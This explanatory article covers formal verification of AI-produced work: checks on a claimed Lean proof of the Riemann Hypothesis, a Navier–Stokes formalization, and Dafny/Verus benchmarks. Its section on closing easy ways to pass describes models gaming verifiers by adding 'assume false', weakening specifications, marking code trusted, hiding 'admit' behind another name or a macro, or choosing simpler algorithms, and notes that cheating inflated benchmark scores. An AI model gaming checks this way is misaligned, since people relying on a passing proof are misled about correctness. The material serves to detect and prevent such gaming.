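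On 12 November 2026, Buzzard published four questions to ask about a collection of Lean code, especially one that an AI has written. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

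The third question is needed because code elsewhere in a project can change the meaning of a statement that looks correct. Buzzard recommends the comparator for this question and its `--paranoid` mode for the fourth. None of the questions covers the last premise in the argument from acceptance to truth, which is that the announcement claims no more than the formal statement.

### One line of Lean for the Riemann Hypothesis

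The Riemann zeta function, ζ(s), is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which they call the trivial zeros. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

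On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he made with Claude. It consists of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. A prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and he writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The Lean code was therefore the only evidence for the result.

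Buzzard's first question was easy to answer because Mathlib already had a definition of the hypothesis. Slightly rearranged, it is:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
    (∀ k : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

Here ℂ is the set of complex numbers and `s.re` is the real part of s. The first condition picks out the zeros, and the last excludes the trivial ones. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the conditions one at a time and uses Lean to prove the effect of each removal. Without the last condition, the statement is false, because −2 is a zero whose real part is not 1/2.

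David Loeffler's first version of the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis lacked the condition s ≠ 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must have a value at every input, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. If that arbitrary value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a trivial reason, like the misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean can prove that the value is not 0, so adding the condition does not change the statement's meaning.

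Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already described the definition in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof.

A further result makes an error in the definition even less likely. Maier reports that volunteers combined the proof with an existing formalization to obtain Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, and that the result passed a full comparator run. Robin's inequality says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of its divisors is less than

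e^γ · n · ln(ln n)

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. For n = 10,080, the sum is 39,312 and the limit is about 39,877. This statement doesn't mention the zeta function, so someone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of ζ can read Robin's inequality instead.

### The first day of checking

Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files without an error by 16:43 UTC on release day. He also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build with the official copies and found them identical, which rules out a doctored definition of the zeta function. By the next day, dozens of people had reported successful builds that produced the same export, the file of finished proofs that external checkers read.

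Matching exports matter because most people can't do the build themselves. Sutherland put the export (61.6 GB, or 7.7 GB compressed) online with its hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Anyone can download the file, use the hash to confirm that it is the same one, and run a checker on it without compiling Alpöge's code. The export contains only data, so any malicious code in the original files can't interfere with the checkers.

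For the third question, volunteers wrote a separate file that states the theorem and imports only Mathlib. The comparator and con-leche, the checker with a consistency proof, both confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check rules out the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits described, which worked in the version of Lean that Sutherland used but left an extra axiom in the list of those it depends on.

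The fourth question mattered more than usual because, as Maier notes, some of the code uses tactics that skip Lean's ordinary checks and leave everything to the kernel. Sutherland replayed the compiled files one by one, and Lean's own kernel accepted them all. Nanoda and con-leche accepted the export. Lean4lean also accepted all the files, although five exceeded its default step limit and passed only after Sutherland raised it.

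The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time declined the proof because they did not support one of its types. A newer version of con-leche supported it. So a checker may need updating before it can handle a proof this large and varied.

The Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), at 13:55 UTC on 21 November. They answered yes to the first three questions, reported that the proof was valid, and expressed "full confidence" that it was correct. They listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Maier gives a slightly different account, writing that on the morning of 22 November the official kernel had not yet finished checking the full export and Buzzard was still waiting for the complete comparator run.

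The difference is minor because the official kernel had already accepted the same proof file by file, and other kernels had accepted it too. But the certificate seems to have come out before the slowest check finished.

Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran separate checks, both with Claude Code, so Claude helped to check a proof that it had written. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes Rubinstein's verification. If an agent had reported a check that it never ran, the public logs, scripts and hashes would make this easy to expose, and other people got the same results. Claude also wrote con-leche, but Chris Bailey's nanoda gives the same verdict without con-leche.

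### Compiling is slow and rechecking is fast

Compiling is slow because Lean must run every tactic to rebuild the proof. An external checker skips that work and reads the finished proof. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that compiling Alpöge's files takes 21 hours on a powerful cloud server. A checker that runs many threads in parallel can check the exported proof in minutes.

| Task | Computer | Time | Source |
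| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compile the original proof | large Amazon server | 21 hours | Jay |
| Recheck its export with nanoda | 80 threads | 27 min 42 s | Sutherland |
| Recheck its export with con-leche | 64 threads, about 50 GB of memory | 3 min 15 s | Sutherland |
| Compile a shortened proof, with Mathlib ready | 12 cores, 24 GB of memory | 1 to 2 hours | Jay |
| Run the comparator with six kernels on the shortened proof | university cluster | 5 hours | Rubinstein |

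The official kernel's run over the export was unfinished after a day and a half, which is unsurprising because the kernel uses only one thread. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads, which could amount to as much as 37 hours on one, and the official kernel takes about twice as long as nanoda on Mathlib.

The shortened proof came out on 25 November. Volunteers had tried to delete unused code from the original, but Jay reports that they could remove only about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the whole proof instead. Their compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, less than 0.5% of the original. A second edition, meant for readers, has about 300,000 lines.

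Rubinstein's comparator run on the compact edition finished the next day, and all six kernels accepted the proof. His cluster does not allow the comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result. The compact edition is a rewriting of the original proof, so it isn't independent evidence that the strategy works. But it is much easier to check, and it establishes the theorem without relying on the original 17 million lines.

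The two versions state their theorems in identical words but use different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland found that the main definitions were the same but some definitions they depend on had changed, and that he had not formally checked that the two sets were equivalent. Artificial Wasteland's 32 test theorems pass with both.

Checking a proof by reading it can take much longer. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis. Torres notes that Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in the proof using AI models.

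Few large proofs will be as easy to certify as Alpöge's. The Riemann Hypothesis can be stated in one line because Mathlib already defines the zeta function, and experts had examined that line before anyone had a proof. Stating either the Hodge conjecture or the classification of finite simple groups requires thousands of lines of new definitions. Because the Riemann Hypothesis is famous, dozens of volunteers with large computers also dropped other work to check the proof. They are unlikely to do the same for each of the hundreds of files in OpenAI's October release.

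### What Lean checked about the generalized hypothesis

The joint statement covers only the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge also announced the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function such as

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

The signs here follow a repeating pattern called a Dirichlet character. Each character has an L-function, and together these functions help count primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of these functions with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2.

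Alpöge's main file contains five theorems. Two state the ordinary Riemann Hypothesis, once with Mathlib's definition and once in equivalent words. The other three concern Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland's comparison with con-leche confirmed that all five match the separate statement file, and the kernels checked their proofs. Rubinstein's builds and checks also covered all five. The generalized result therefore has the same support as the ordinary one on Buzzard's last three questions.

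They differ on the first question. Mathlib defines Dirichlet L-functions, but the three statements about them come from Alpöge's release and had not been reviewed before. Rubinstein has since published an explanation of why the statements express the usual hypothesis, and Artificial Wasteland has tested their conditions.

One of those tests concerns the smallest details of the range. Take the character that is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones. Its L-function is

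(1 − 2⁻ˢ) · ζ(s)

The first factor is 0 whenever s = 2πik/ln 2 for a whole number k, and all these points have real part 0. The formal statement excludes these zeros because it requires the real part to be greater than 0. If it had also allowed real part 0, they would have refuted it. The statements are short enough for any number theorist who reads Lean to check, and they look right, though people have scrutinized them for days, compared with more than a year for Mathlib's definition.

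Mathematicians often use "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" to cover more than Dirichlet L-functions, including the L-functions of elliptic curves. Sutherland and Maier point out that the release proves nothing about these other L-functions. An announcement that Claude has proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is therefore correct only if it refers to the version for Dirichlet L-functions.

### A Navier–Stokes proof in two versions

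The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The result came with both a readable paper and a Lean proof. OpenAI's agents found the argument in about 88 hours, and its model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalize and verify it in Lean (quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*).

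Hales lists the Lean theorem as "forced blowup" because it is about flows with an outside force. The official problem allows such flows, so OpenAI's headline matches what Lean checked. The theorem does not cover the stronger claim that a fluid can break down without an outside force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof of that claim in November, also with heavy use of AI and with its own Lean version. Terence Tao describes their general strategy as broadly clear but says the written proof needs more work (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

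*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) says that OpenAI's paper and its Lean proof do not contain the same argument. It distinguishes two tasks that people call autoformalization. In one, the theorem is already stated correctly in Lean, and the AI uses a written proof to look for any proof that Lean will accept. In the other, the AI must translate every definition and step of the text faithfully. An AI that succeeds at the first task may have repaired or replaced a faulty step, as Aristotle did with its own draft for the 2025 olympiad.

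Because of the mismatch, the Lean proof supports the paper's conclusion but not its argument, which needs ordinary refereeing. The Lean theorem itself is unaffected.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (predicting whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. Their theorem applies to methods that must work for every text, so experts can still settle the meaning of one short statement, as they did for the Riemann Hypothesis. Torres observes that Alpöge's release avoids any mismatch between a written proof and a Lean proof because it has no written proof. Readable accounts of it will need separate checks.

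## AI-written programs verified with Dafny and Verus

For a program, the specification takes the place of the theorem, and in Dafny and Verus it sits in the same file as the code. The Dafny method below adds up the first n odd numbers, which always sum to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. It is adapted from an example in *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an AI system that writes such programs.

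```dafny
method Sum(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * n
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant total == k * k
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    decreases n - k
  {
    total := total + 2 * k + 1;
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which every caller must satisfy. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which must hold when the method returns. Dafny can't run the loop for every possible n, so it relies on loop invariants, statements that hold before the first pass through the loop and after every pass. The `decreases` line gives a termination measure, a quantity that shrinks with every pass and can't shrink forever, in this case the number of passes left. Dafny can infer the measure for a loop this simple, but the programmer has to write it for harder loops.

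Invariants and termination measures are proof hints. They help the verifier and have no effect when the program runs.

### How Dafny checks a loop

Loop invariants work by induction on the number of passes, as *Clover* (2023), an early paper on AI-written Dafny, explains. For `Sum`, the verification conditions that Dafny sends to the SMT solver amount to this:

- Start: if n ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n and 0 = 0².
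- Each pass: if 0 ≤ k < n and total = k², then 0 ≤ k + 1 ≤ n and total + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)².
- End: if 0 ≤ k ≤ n, total = k² and k is not less than n, then total = n².
- Termination: if k < n, then n − k is greater than 0, and it falls when k goes up by 1.

All four are true for all whole numbers, so Dafny accepts the method.

Now suppose a model writes the same code but leaves out the invariant `0 <= k <= n`. Dafny then reports that it could not prove the postcondition, although the code is correct. The end formula fails because the remaining invariant allows k to be greater than n when the loop stops. For example, n = 3, k = 5 and a total of 25 satisfy that invariant and end the loop, but the postcondition requires a total of 9. The program never reaches these values, because k goes up from 0 one step at a time and stops at 3. Dafny cannot use this fact in the proof, because it carries over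 only the invariants from earlier passes.

The model might respond by adding `0 <= k < n`. Dafny then reports two different errors. The invariant is false at the start if n is 0, and false after the last pass, when k equals n. Changing `<` to `<=` fixes both. When the loop ends, k is neither less nor greater than n, so it equals n, and the postcondition follows.

The solver can also fail to prove true formulas. For a statement about every element of a list, for example, it must choose which elements to try, and Verus programmers guide this choice with annotations called triggers. A badly placed trigger can make the solver run forever or run out of memory, as Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) note in *TLA-Verus*. A rejected program may therefore have a bug, lack a hint, or be too hard for the solver to verify as written.

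### What Verus adds for Rust

Verus applies the same method to Rust, a language that many developers use for operating systems and other software where memory errors are dangerous. Rust's ownership rules save Verus a lot of work by preventing two usable mutable references from pointing to the same place in memory. In most languages, if a function receives references to two numbers and sets the first to 1 and the second to 2, the first may no longer be 1, because both references could point to the same number. A Dafny programmer working with references to mutable objects has to state that the objects are different, and has to list in a `modifies` clause everything that a method may change.

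Rust allows only one active reference that can change a given value, so its compiler rejects any call that passes the same variable through two such references. Verus can therefore treat the values behind them as separate, with no formulas about memory. The company Asymptotic relies on the same rule to translate Rust into Lean. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reference that can change a value becomes one input value and one output value. For raw pointers and memory shared between threads, Verus uses permissions, which are values that exist only in the proof and that the ownership rules prevent code from copying.

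Verus is also stricter about arithmetic. Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, but an unsigned 32-bit integer in Rust can't exceed 4,294,967,295. A Verus version of `Sum` that uses these integers must prove that the total stays within this limit, so it needs another precondition, that n is at most 65,535.

### Errors as feedback

Most AI systems for this work use much the same loop as AlphaProof Nexus. A model writes code, annotations or both, and software checks for forbidden shortcuts and runs the verifier. The model then revises its work to fix any errors, until the file passes or the attempts run out. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) allowed five attempts on most tasks. AxDafny allows up to 20, and after each one a model updates a page of lessons from the attempts so far.

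A verifier's error messages help much more than extra attempts alone. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 200 competition problems in Rust, for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to write Verus proofs. Ten independent attempts raised its success rate from 10.5% to 20.5%, while ten rounds of repair with Verus's error messages raised it from 14.5% to 48.5%. The small model GLM-4.7-Flash stayed at 2.5% with repair. The benefit of repair also varied by model in *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where Gemini 3 Flash almost tripled its success rate in Dafny over 15 rounds and an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, soon stopped improving.

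### Three different tasks

Bursuc and colleagues call writing verified code from a specification "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding" from a loose description. Scores can come from three different tasks, which *P³* (2026) also separates in a comparison.

- Adding proof hints to given code. The program and its specification are fixed and normally correct, so a failure doesn't mean that the program has a bug.
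- Writing code and proof for a given specification. A pass means that new code meets a standard someone else set. The model can choose whichever program is easiest to verify.
- Writing the specification as well. The verifier compares the code with the model's own specification, so something else has to compare that specification with the original request.

VeriContest measures how well models write programs, specifications and proofs for the same 1,006 problems. Given an English description and one attempt at each task, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that passed the tests for 97.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2%. Given the correct code and specification, it found a proof for 13.8%. Given only the description, it produced a complete verified program for 6.8%.

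To grade a specification, Xie and colleagues have a model prove that its preconditions are equivalent to the reference ones, and Verus checks the proof. Postconditions are usually too complicated for this, so a tool called Post2Exe turns them into small programs and tests whether they accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The tool also exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in drafts of the benchmark. In one problem, the program must find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 for each if the number is absent. The draft specification accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

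### From DafnyBench to the vericoding benchmark

Early work used small sets of programs. Clover checked whether a Dafny program, its annotations and its English description were consistent with one another. Some of Clover's examples have specifications that almost repeat the code. *DafnyBench* (2024) included these examples in a much larger collection of 782 programs. Models were given the programs with invariants and assertions removed, and had to put back enough of them for Dafny to accept each file. Claude 3 Opus, the best model at the time, succeeded on 68% of the programs.

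Scores on DafnyBench then rose quickly. Bursuc and colleagues measured 89.2% for Claude Opus 4.1 in September 2025, and Breen and colleagues reached 92.7% in June 2026 with AxDafny and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Breen and colleagues report a gain of 6.5 points over another system, DafnyPro, which scored 86.2%, but the gain over Opus 4.1 is 3.5 points. Differences this small may not mean much, because *DafnyPro* (2026) reports that cheating had inflated earlier results and that several programs in the benchmark did not compile.

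*AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) brought the same task to Rust, using AI agents that imitate the stages a human expert goes through to build a proof. Its benchmark, Verus-Bench, has 150 short functions. AlphaVerus addressed a shortage of examples by having a model translate verified Dafny programs into Verus and learn from the translations that passed the verifier and a filter against cheating. Strelbytska and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.3% on Verus-Bench, so the benchmark can now show little further improvement.

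VERINA (189 problems) and CLEVER (161 problems) are Lean benchmarks from 2025 that cover specifications, code and proofs. *VERINA* (2025) justifies its use of Lean by citing the language's growing use for production code, and argues that the main difficulties are the same in Dafny and Verus. Bursuc and colleagues included both sets in their own benchmark but gave models the specifications. Even so, the best single model solved only 15.3% of the VERINA problems and 3.7% of the CLEVER problems.

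The full benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The models saw the formal specifications without English descriptions, and adding descriptions to a subset of the tasks did not help. The best-known results, 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean, are the shares of tasks that at least one of nine models solved. Each model alone solved a smaller share, as the table shows. The table also includes results from AlgoVeri, which poses the same 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages.

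| Result | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bursuc and colleagues, any of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted by the verifier | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues, same submissions after a check for cheating and simpler algorithms | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

Bursuc and colleagues used different mixtures of tasks in each language, so their figures alone can't show that Dafny is easier. AlgoVeri uses matching specifications, so its figures can show this, at least for this model. The amount of training data may explain part of the gap. Breen and colleagues counted about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, against 400 million in Python, while *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (2024) reported fewer than 500 verified Verus files there.

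Some successful solutions also met specifications that did not describe the intended task. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% had overly weak specifications and another 15% had ones that an AI model had translated badly from another language.

### The state of things in late 2026

These numbers are already out of date for proof writing. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the 50 VeriContest problems with the longest reference proofs, all over 500 lines. The model had up to ten attempts to write each proof in Verus under the benchmark's rules. It solved 18 problems on the first attempt and 49 in all, at a median cost of 92 cents. Five months earlier, GPT-5.5 had needed ten rounds of repair to solve just under half of a more ordinary sample.

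The reference proofs had been public since May, so Opus 5.5 may have seen some of them in training. The paper's main experiment largely avoids this problem by using Lean, in which no proofs of these programs existed. Asymptotic's software translated all 1,007 programs then in the collection, along with their specifications, into Lean. Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours for $1,792. A second run tried the cheap model GPT-6 Luna first and used Opus only for the theorems Luna had not proved. Its recorded costs were $643. Asymptotic was testing its own product, but Lean's kernel checked every proof, and the proofs used only Lean's three standard axioms.

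The translated specifications need separate evidence. The benchmark's test cases confirmed 658 of them. Of the other 349, an AI agent reviewed 169 individually and only a sample of 40 from another 178. The agent found none of the 209 it reviewed to be wrong or weaker than the original.

For programs of this size, finding the proof is no longer the main obstacle, but writing the specification may still be. The best result for the whole task on VeriContest's LeetCode problems is 7.8%, from VCG, a system described in *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026). VCG runs on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so current models could well do better.

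### Operating systems and other large programs

Competition problems are a poor guide to large systems. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) draws 849 functions from eight verified Rust projects, including operating systems, storage systems and a memory allocator. Its tasks average 498 lines of specification, compared with eight in Verus-Bench. Loop invariants like those in `Sum` make up less than 2% of the proofs, and most of the work is splitting an argument into lemmas.

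Success rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 94% for Claude Opus 4.5. One of the operating systems, Atmosphere, was not public when developers trained these models, and Opus 4.5 still proved 93% of its functions, so memorization doesn't explain the results. In an operating system project, models also completed 33 proofs that human experts had not yet finished.

The standard tasks contain a lot of help, because the file keeps the statements of any lemmas the human experts used. When Yang and colleagues removed these statements from the 460 tasks that had any, Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 92% to 87%. On the hardest project, which manages clusters of computers, it proved only 41% of the tasks without the lemmas, at $96 per task.

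Verification tasks inside a full project also require finding the right definitions and lemmas among many files. *KVerus* (2026) describes a system that retrieves them automatically and solved 51% of such tasks. It also verified 23 previously unverified functions in CortenMM, a memory manager for the Asterinas operating system, writing 1,387 lines of proof.

In these projects, people had already written a specification for each function. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes AI agents that write the specifications too. Many copies of Claude Code work in parallel to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, in the proof assistant Rocq. The agents may change the specification of any internal function. If two of these specifications are incompatible, the proof of a single theorem about the whole system fails. A reader can therefore concentrate on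 that theorem and the axioms it depends on, much as a user of Aristotle can ignore its lemmas.

Strelbytska and colleagues used Verus to verify designs instead of finished code. They translated models of real distributed systems into Verus from TLA+, a language for describing how systems change over time. AI agents proved 3,094 of 5,160 properties that the translation program had produced. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro solved all 40 tasks. Weaker models had the most trouble with liveness, the claim that something good eventually happens, such as a request getting an answer.

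AI agents have also started to shrink Verus's trusted base, the software that must be correct for its proofs to be reliable. This normally includes the whole Z3 solver. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), Z3 has to produce a certificate with each result, and small verified programs built by agents check the certificates. This removed Z3 from the trusted base for the Rust packages tested, but the proofs still depend on Verus translating the program into the right formulas.

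### Closing the easy ways to pass

A verifier accepts whatever follows from the code and assumptions in the file it receives. Programmers need assumptions to state facts they can't prove, such as how hardware behaves, but a model can also use them to skip the proof. In `Sum`, adding `assume false;` just before the end would make any postcondition provable.

| Shortcut | Examples | Rule against it |
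| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume the conclusion | `assume` in Dafny; `assume` or `admit` in Verus | Reject any new assumption |
| Weaken the specification | change it to `ensures true`, add `requires false`, or redefine a term so that it is always true | Compare the submission with the original task |
| Mark code as trusted | `{:verify false}` or `{:extern}` in Dafny; `external_body` in Verus | Reject any new marker of this kind |

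The Verus option `--no-cheating` disallows constructs such as `admit` and `assume`, which let code pass without a full proof. Xie and colleagues run every submission with it. Searching the text for forbidden words is less reliable because a program can import `admit` under the name `shh` or hide `assume(false)` inside a macro. Strelbytska and colleagues guard against both tricks, among others. Their tool rejects such constructs only if they were not in the original task, since real projects contain some for good reasons.

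The simplest way to protect a specification is to prevent the model from editing it. Strelbytska and colleagues tested 11 models by asking only for the missing proof and inserting it into a fresh copy of the file. For longer projects, where an agent has to edit many files, they gave separate computer accounts to the agent that writes proofs, the agent that reviews them and the software that accepts them. The proof-writing agent can request a review but can't approve its own work.

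Some shortcuts break none of these rules. A specification may define the right answer with a function that the program can call. If the postcondition of `Sum` used a function `SumTo(n)`, a model could just write `total := SumTo(n)`. Bursuc and colleagues reduce this by making such functions "ghost", so they exist only for the proof and can't run. A model can also choose an easier algorithm than the one requested. Zhao and colleagues found verified versions of union-find, a standard data structure, that left out the step that makes it fast. They use an AI model to catch such cases, along with outright cheating, and it rejected more than a quarter of Gemini 3 Flash's verified Dafny programs.

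Weakened specifications can also go unnoticed in human-led projects. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports a case study in which an AI agent verified several versions of a linked list in Rust. Assumptions and trusted functions hid that the specifications had become weaker, and Verus still reported success.

### What a pass rate measures

Once the grader blocks these routes, a pass means the verifier proved that the submitted program meets the given specification. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which a model achieved this within its allowed number of attempts, which can differ from the share of programs that are correct. In VeriContest's proof task, every program is already correct, so GPT-5.5's 13.8% measures only how often it wrote a proof that Verus accepted.

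The meaning of a pass also depends on how much the specification requires, which is sometimes almost nothing. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system that writes Dafny programs and then translates them into Python. When the system used Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of its solutions to HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had shown that these programs would finish and would avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list, but not that they would give the right answer.

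The model did not cheat by leaving out the postcondition, since the example in its prompt had none either. The example had only test cases, which Dafny assumes to hold during verification and checks when the program runs. None of the rules in the table above would have caught the missing postcondition.

Vempaty and colleagues prefer a stricter measure, which requires a postcondition that mentions a term defined in a separate specification file. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs meet it. This is too strict for some programs, such as `Sum`, which would fail even though `total == n * n` specifies exactly what the method should return. The 5.3% of programs with any postcondition are a fairer upper limit on how many Dafny had checked for the right answer. In VCG, their own system, every program meets the stricter measure, yet between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

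A specification can fully define the correct answer and still leave out other things users want. Breen and colleagues ran AxDafny's 127 verified solutions to easy and medium competition problems through the original contest tests. Only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specification did not cover speed, and slow programs are often easier to verify.

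One case from *TLA-Verus* shows that a valid proof can establish very little. The task was to prove that a protocol for choosing a leader among several computers never produces two leaders in the same term. The AI agent first argued that this was false and gave a ten-step counterexample, but a second agent found that the first step was impossible. The first agent then proved the property, and Verus accepted the proof. But the proof also revealed a mistake in the protocol's description. No computer in a group of two or more could ever become a candidate, so the property held because such a group could never elect a leader.

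## What a verified program can still get wrong

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a request to sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order and nothing else. In Dafny, it could look like this:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

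This method ignores its input and returns an empty list. Dafny accepts it because the postcondition compares every pair of positions in the output, and an empty list has no pairs.

The obvious repairs are also easy to get wrong. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out the empty list but not a list of zeros. Requiring it to contain the same numbers as well still lets [1, 1, 2] become [1, 2, 2]. The specification has to count repetitions, which Dafny can do with multisets:

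```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

Together, the two conditions allow exactly one correct output for each list of whole numbers. But if the program sorted people by age, two people of the same age could appear in either order. Whether that matters depends on what the user wants.

### Looking for a wrong program that passes

Mutation testing searches for gaps like this one. A tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the verifier on each altered version, or mutant. If a mutant passes, either the change didn't affect the program's behaviour or the specification allows more than one behaviour. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) generated 118,458 mutants of 794 Dafny programs. On average, a program's specification caught 82% of its mutants.

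Someone then has to examine the survivors. Amaral and colleagues looked at 284 of them, which took one person eight hours. Of these, 157 behaved exactly like the original program and 50 were inconclusive. The other 77 led them to five weak specifications, three of which had much the same gap as the sorting example. Those three were for programs that should collect the elements two arrays share, or those found only in the first. The specifications ruled out wrong elements but not missing ones, so an empty list would pass.

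*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) replaces the manual inspection with evidence that anyone can recheck. To show that a specification is weak, the tool supplies a second program that also satisfies it, and an input for which the two programs give different outputs. One program in the paper's collection calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 also satisfies it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1, the original program returns 462.

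To show that a specification is strong, the tool writes a method that calls the program twice on the same input, and Dafny has to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny uses only a method's specification when it verifies a call to that method, so the proof can succeed only if the specification allows a single output. For `Sort`, the proof would fail if the specification required only that the output be ordered.

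Silva and colleagues certified the specification of every method in their collection of AI-written Dafny programs as weak or strong, 91% of them automatically. Of the 3,910 specifications, 3,323 were weak and 587 were strong. Existing labels were unreliable. In the VeriEquivBench benchmark, a language model had labelled 359 specifications in single-method files as strong, but 252 of them were weak. Human annotators did better on another benchmark but still labelled 19 weak specifications as strong.

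A weak specification is not always a mistake, since some tasks have several acceptable answers. A strong specification can also be wrong, as with one in the collection that allowed only one output for each input, but not the output the task description asked for.

### Examples and second readers

A specification can be tested on examples without a program. For the input [3, 1, 2], a sorting specification should accept [1, 2, 3] and reject the empty list. An incomplete specification that requires only that the output be in order accepts both.

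In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues tested specifications that six models wrote in Rocq for the 164 HumanEval problems. Each problem came with hundreds of correct examples, on average, and ten incorrect ones. A model then tried to prove that the specification accepted each correct example. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, and its specifications passed for 28% of the problems.

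The low score partly reflects the difficulty of the proofs. When the same model tried to prove the correct examples for specifications that human experts had written and reviewed, only 30% passed. The incorrect examples rejected none of the specifications that had passed all the correct ones. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that those specifications were precise, but ten incorrect examples per problem may be too few to expose a subtle gap.

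A second model can instead compare the specification with the request. Amster and colleagues argue that a model that sees both at once is biased towards finding what the request led it to expect. In their tool, claimcheck, one model therefore translates the specification back into English without seeing the request, and another compares that translation with the request. They tested it on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The Dafny pairs included 182 faulty ones, all of which had passed the verifier.

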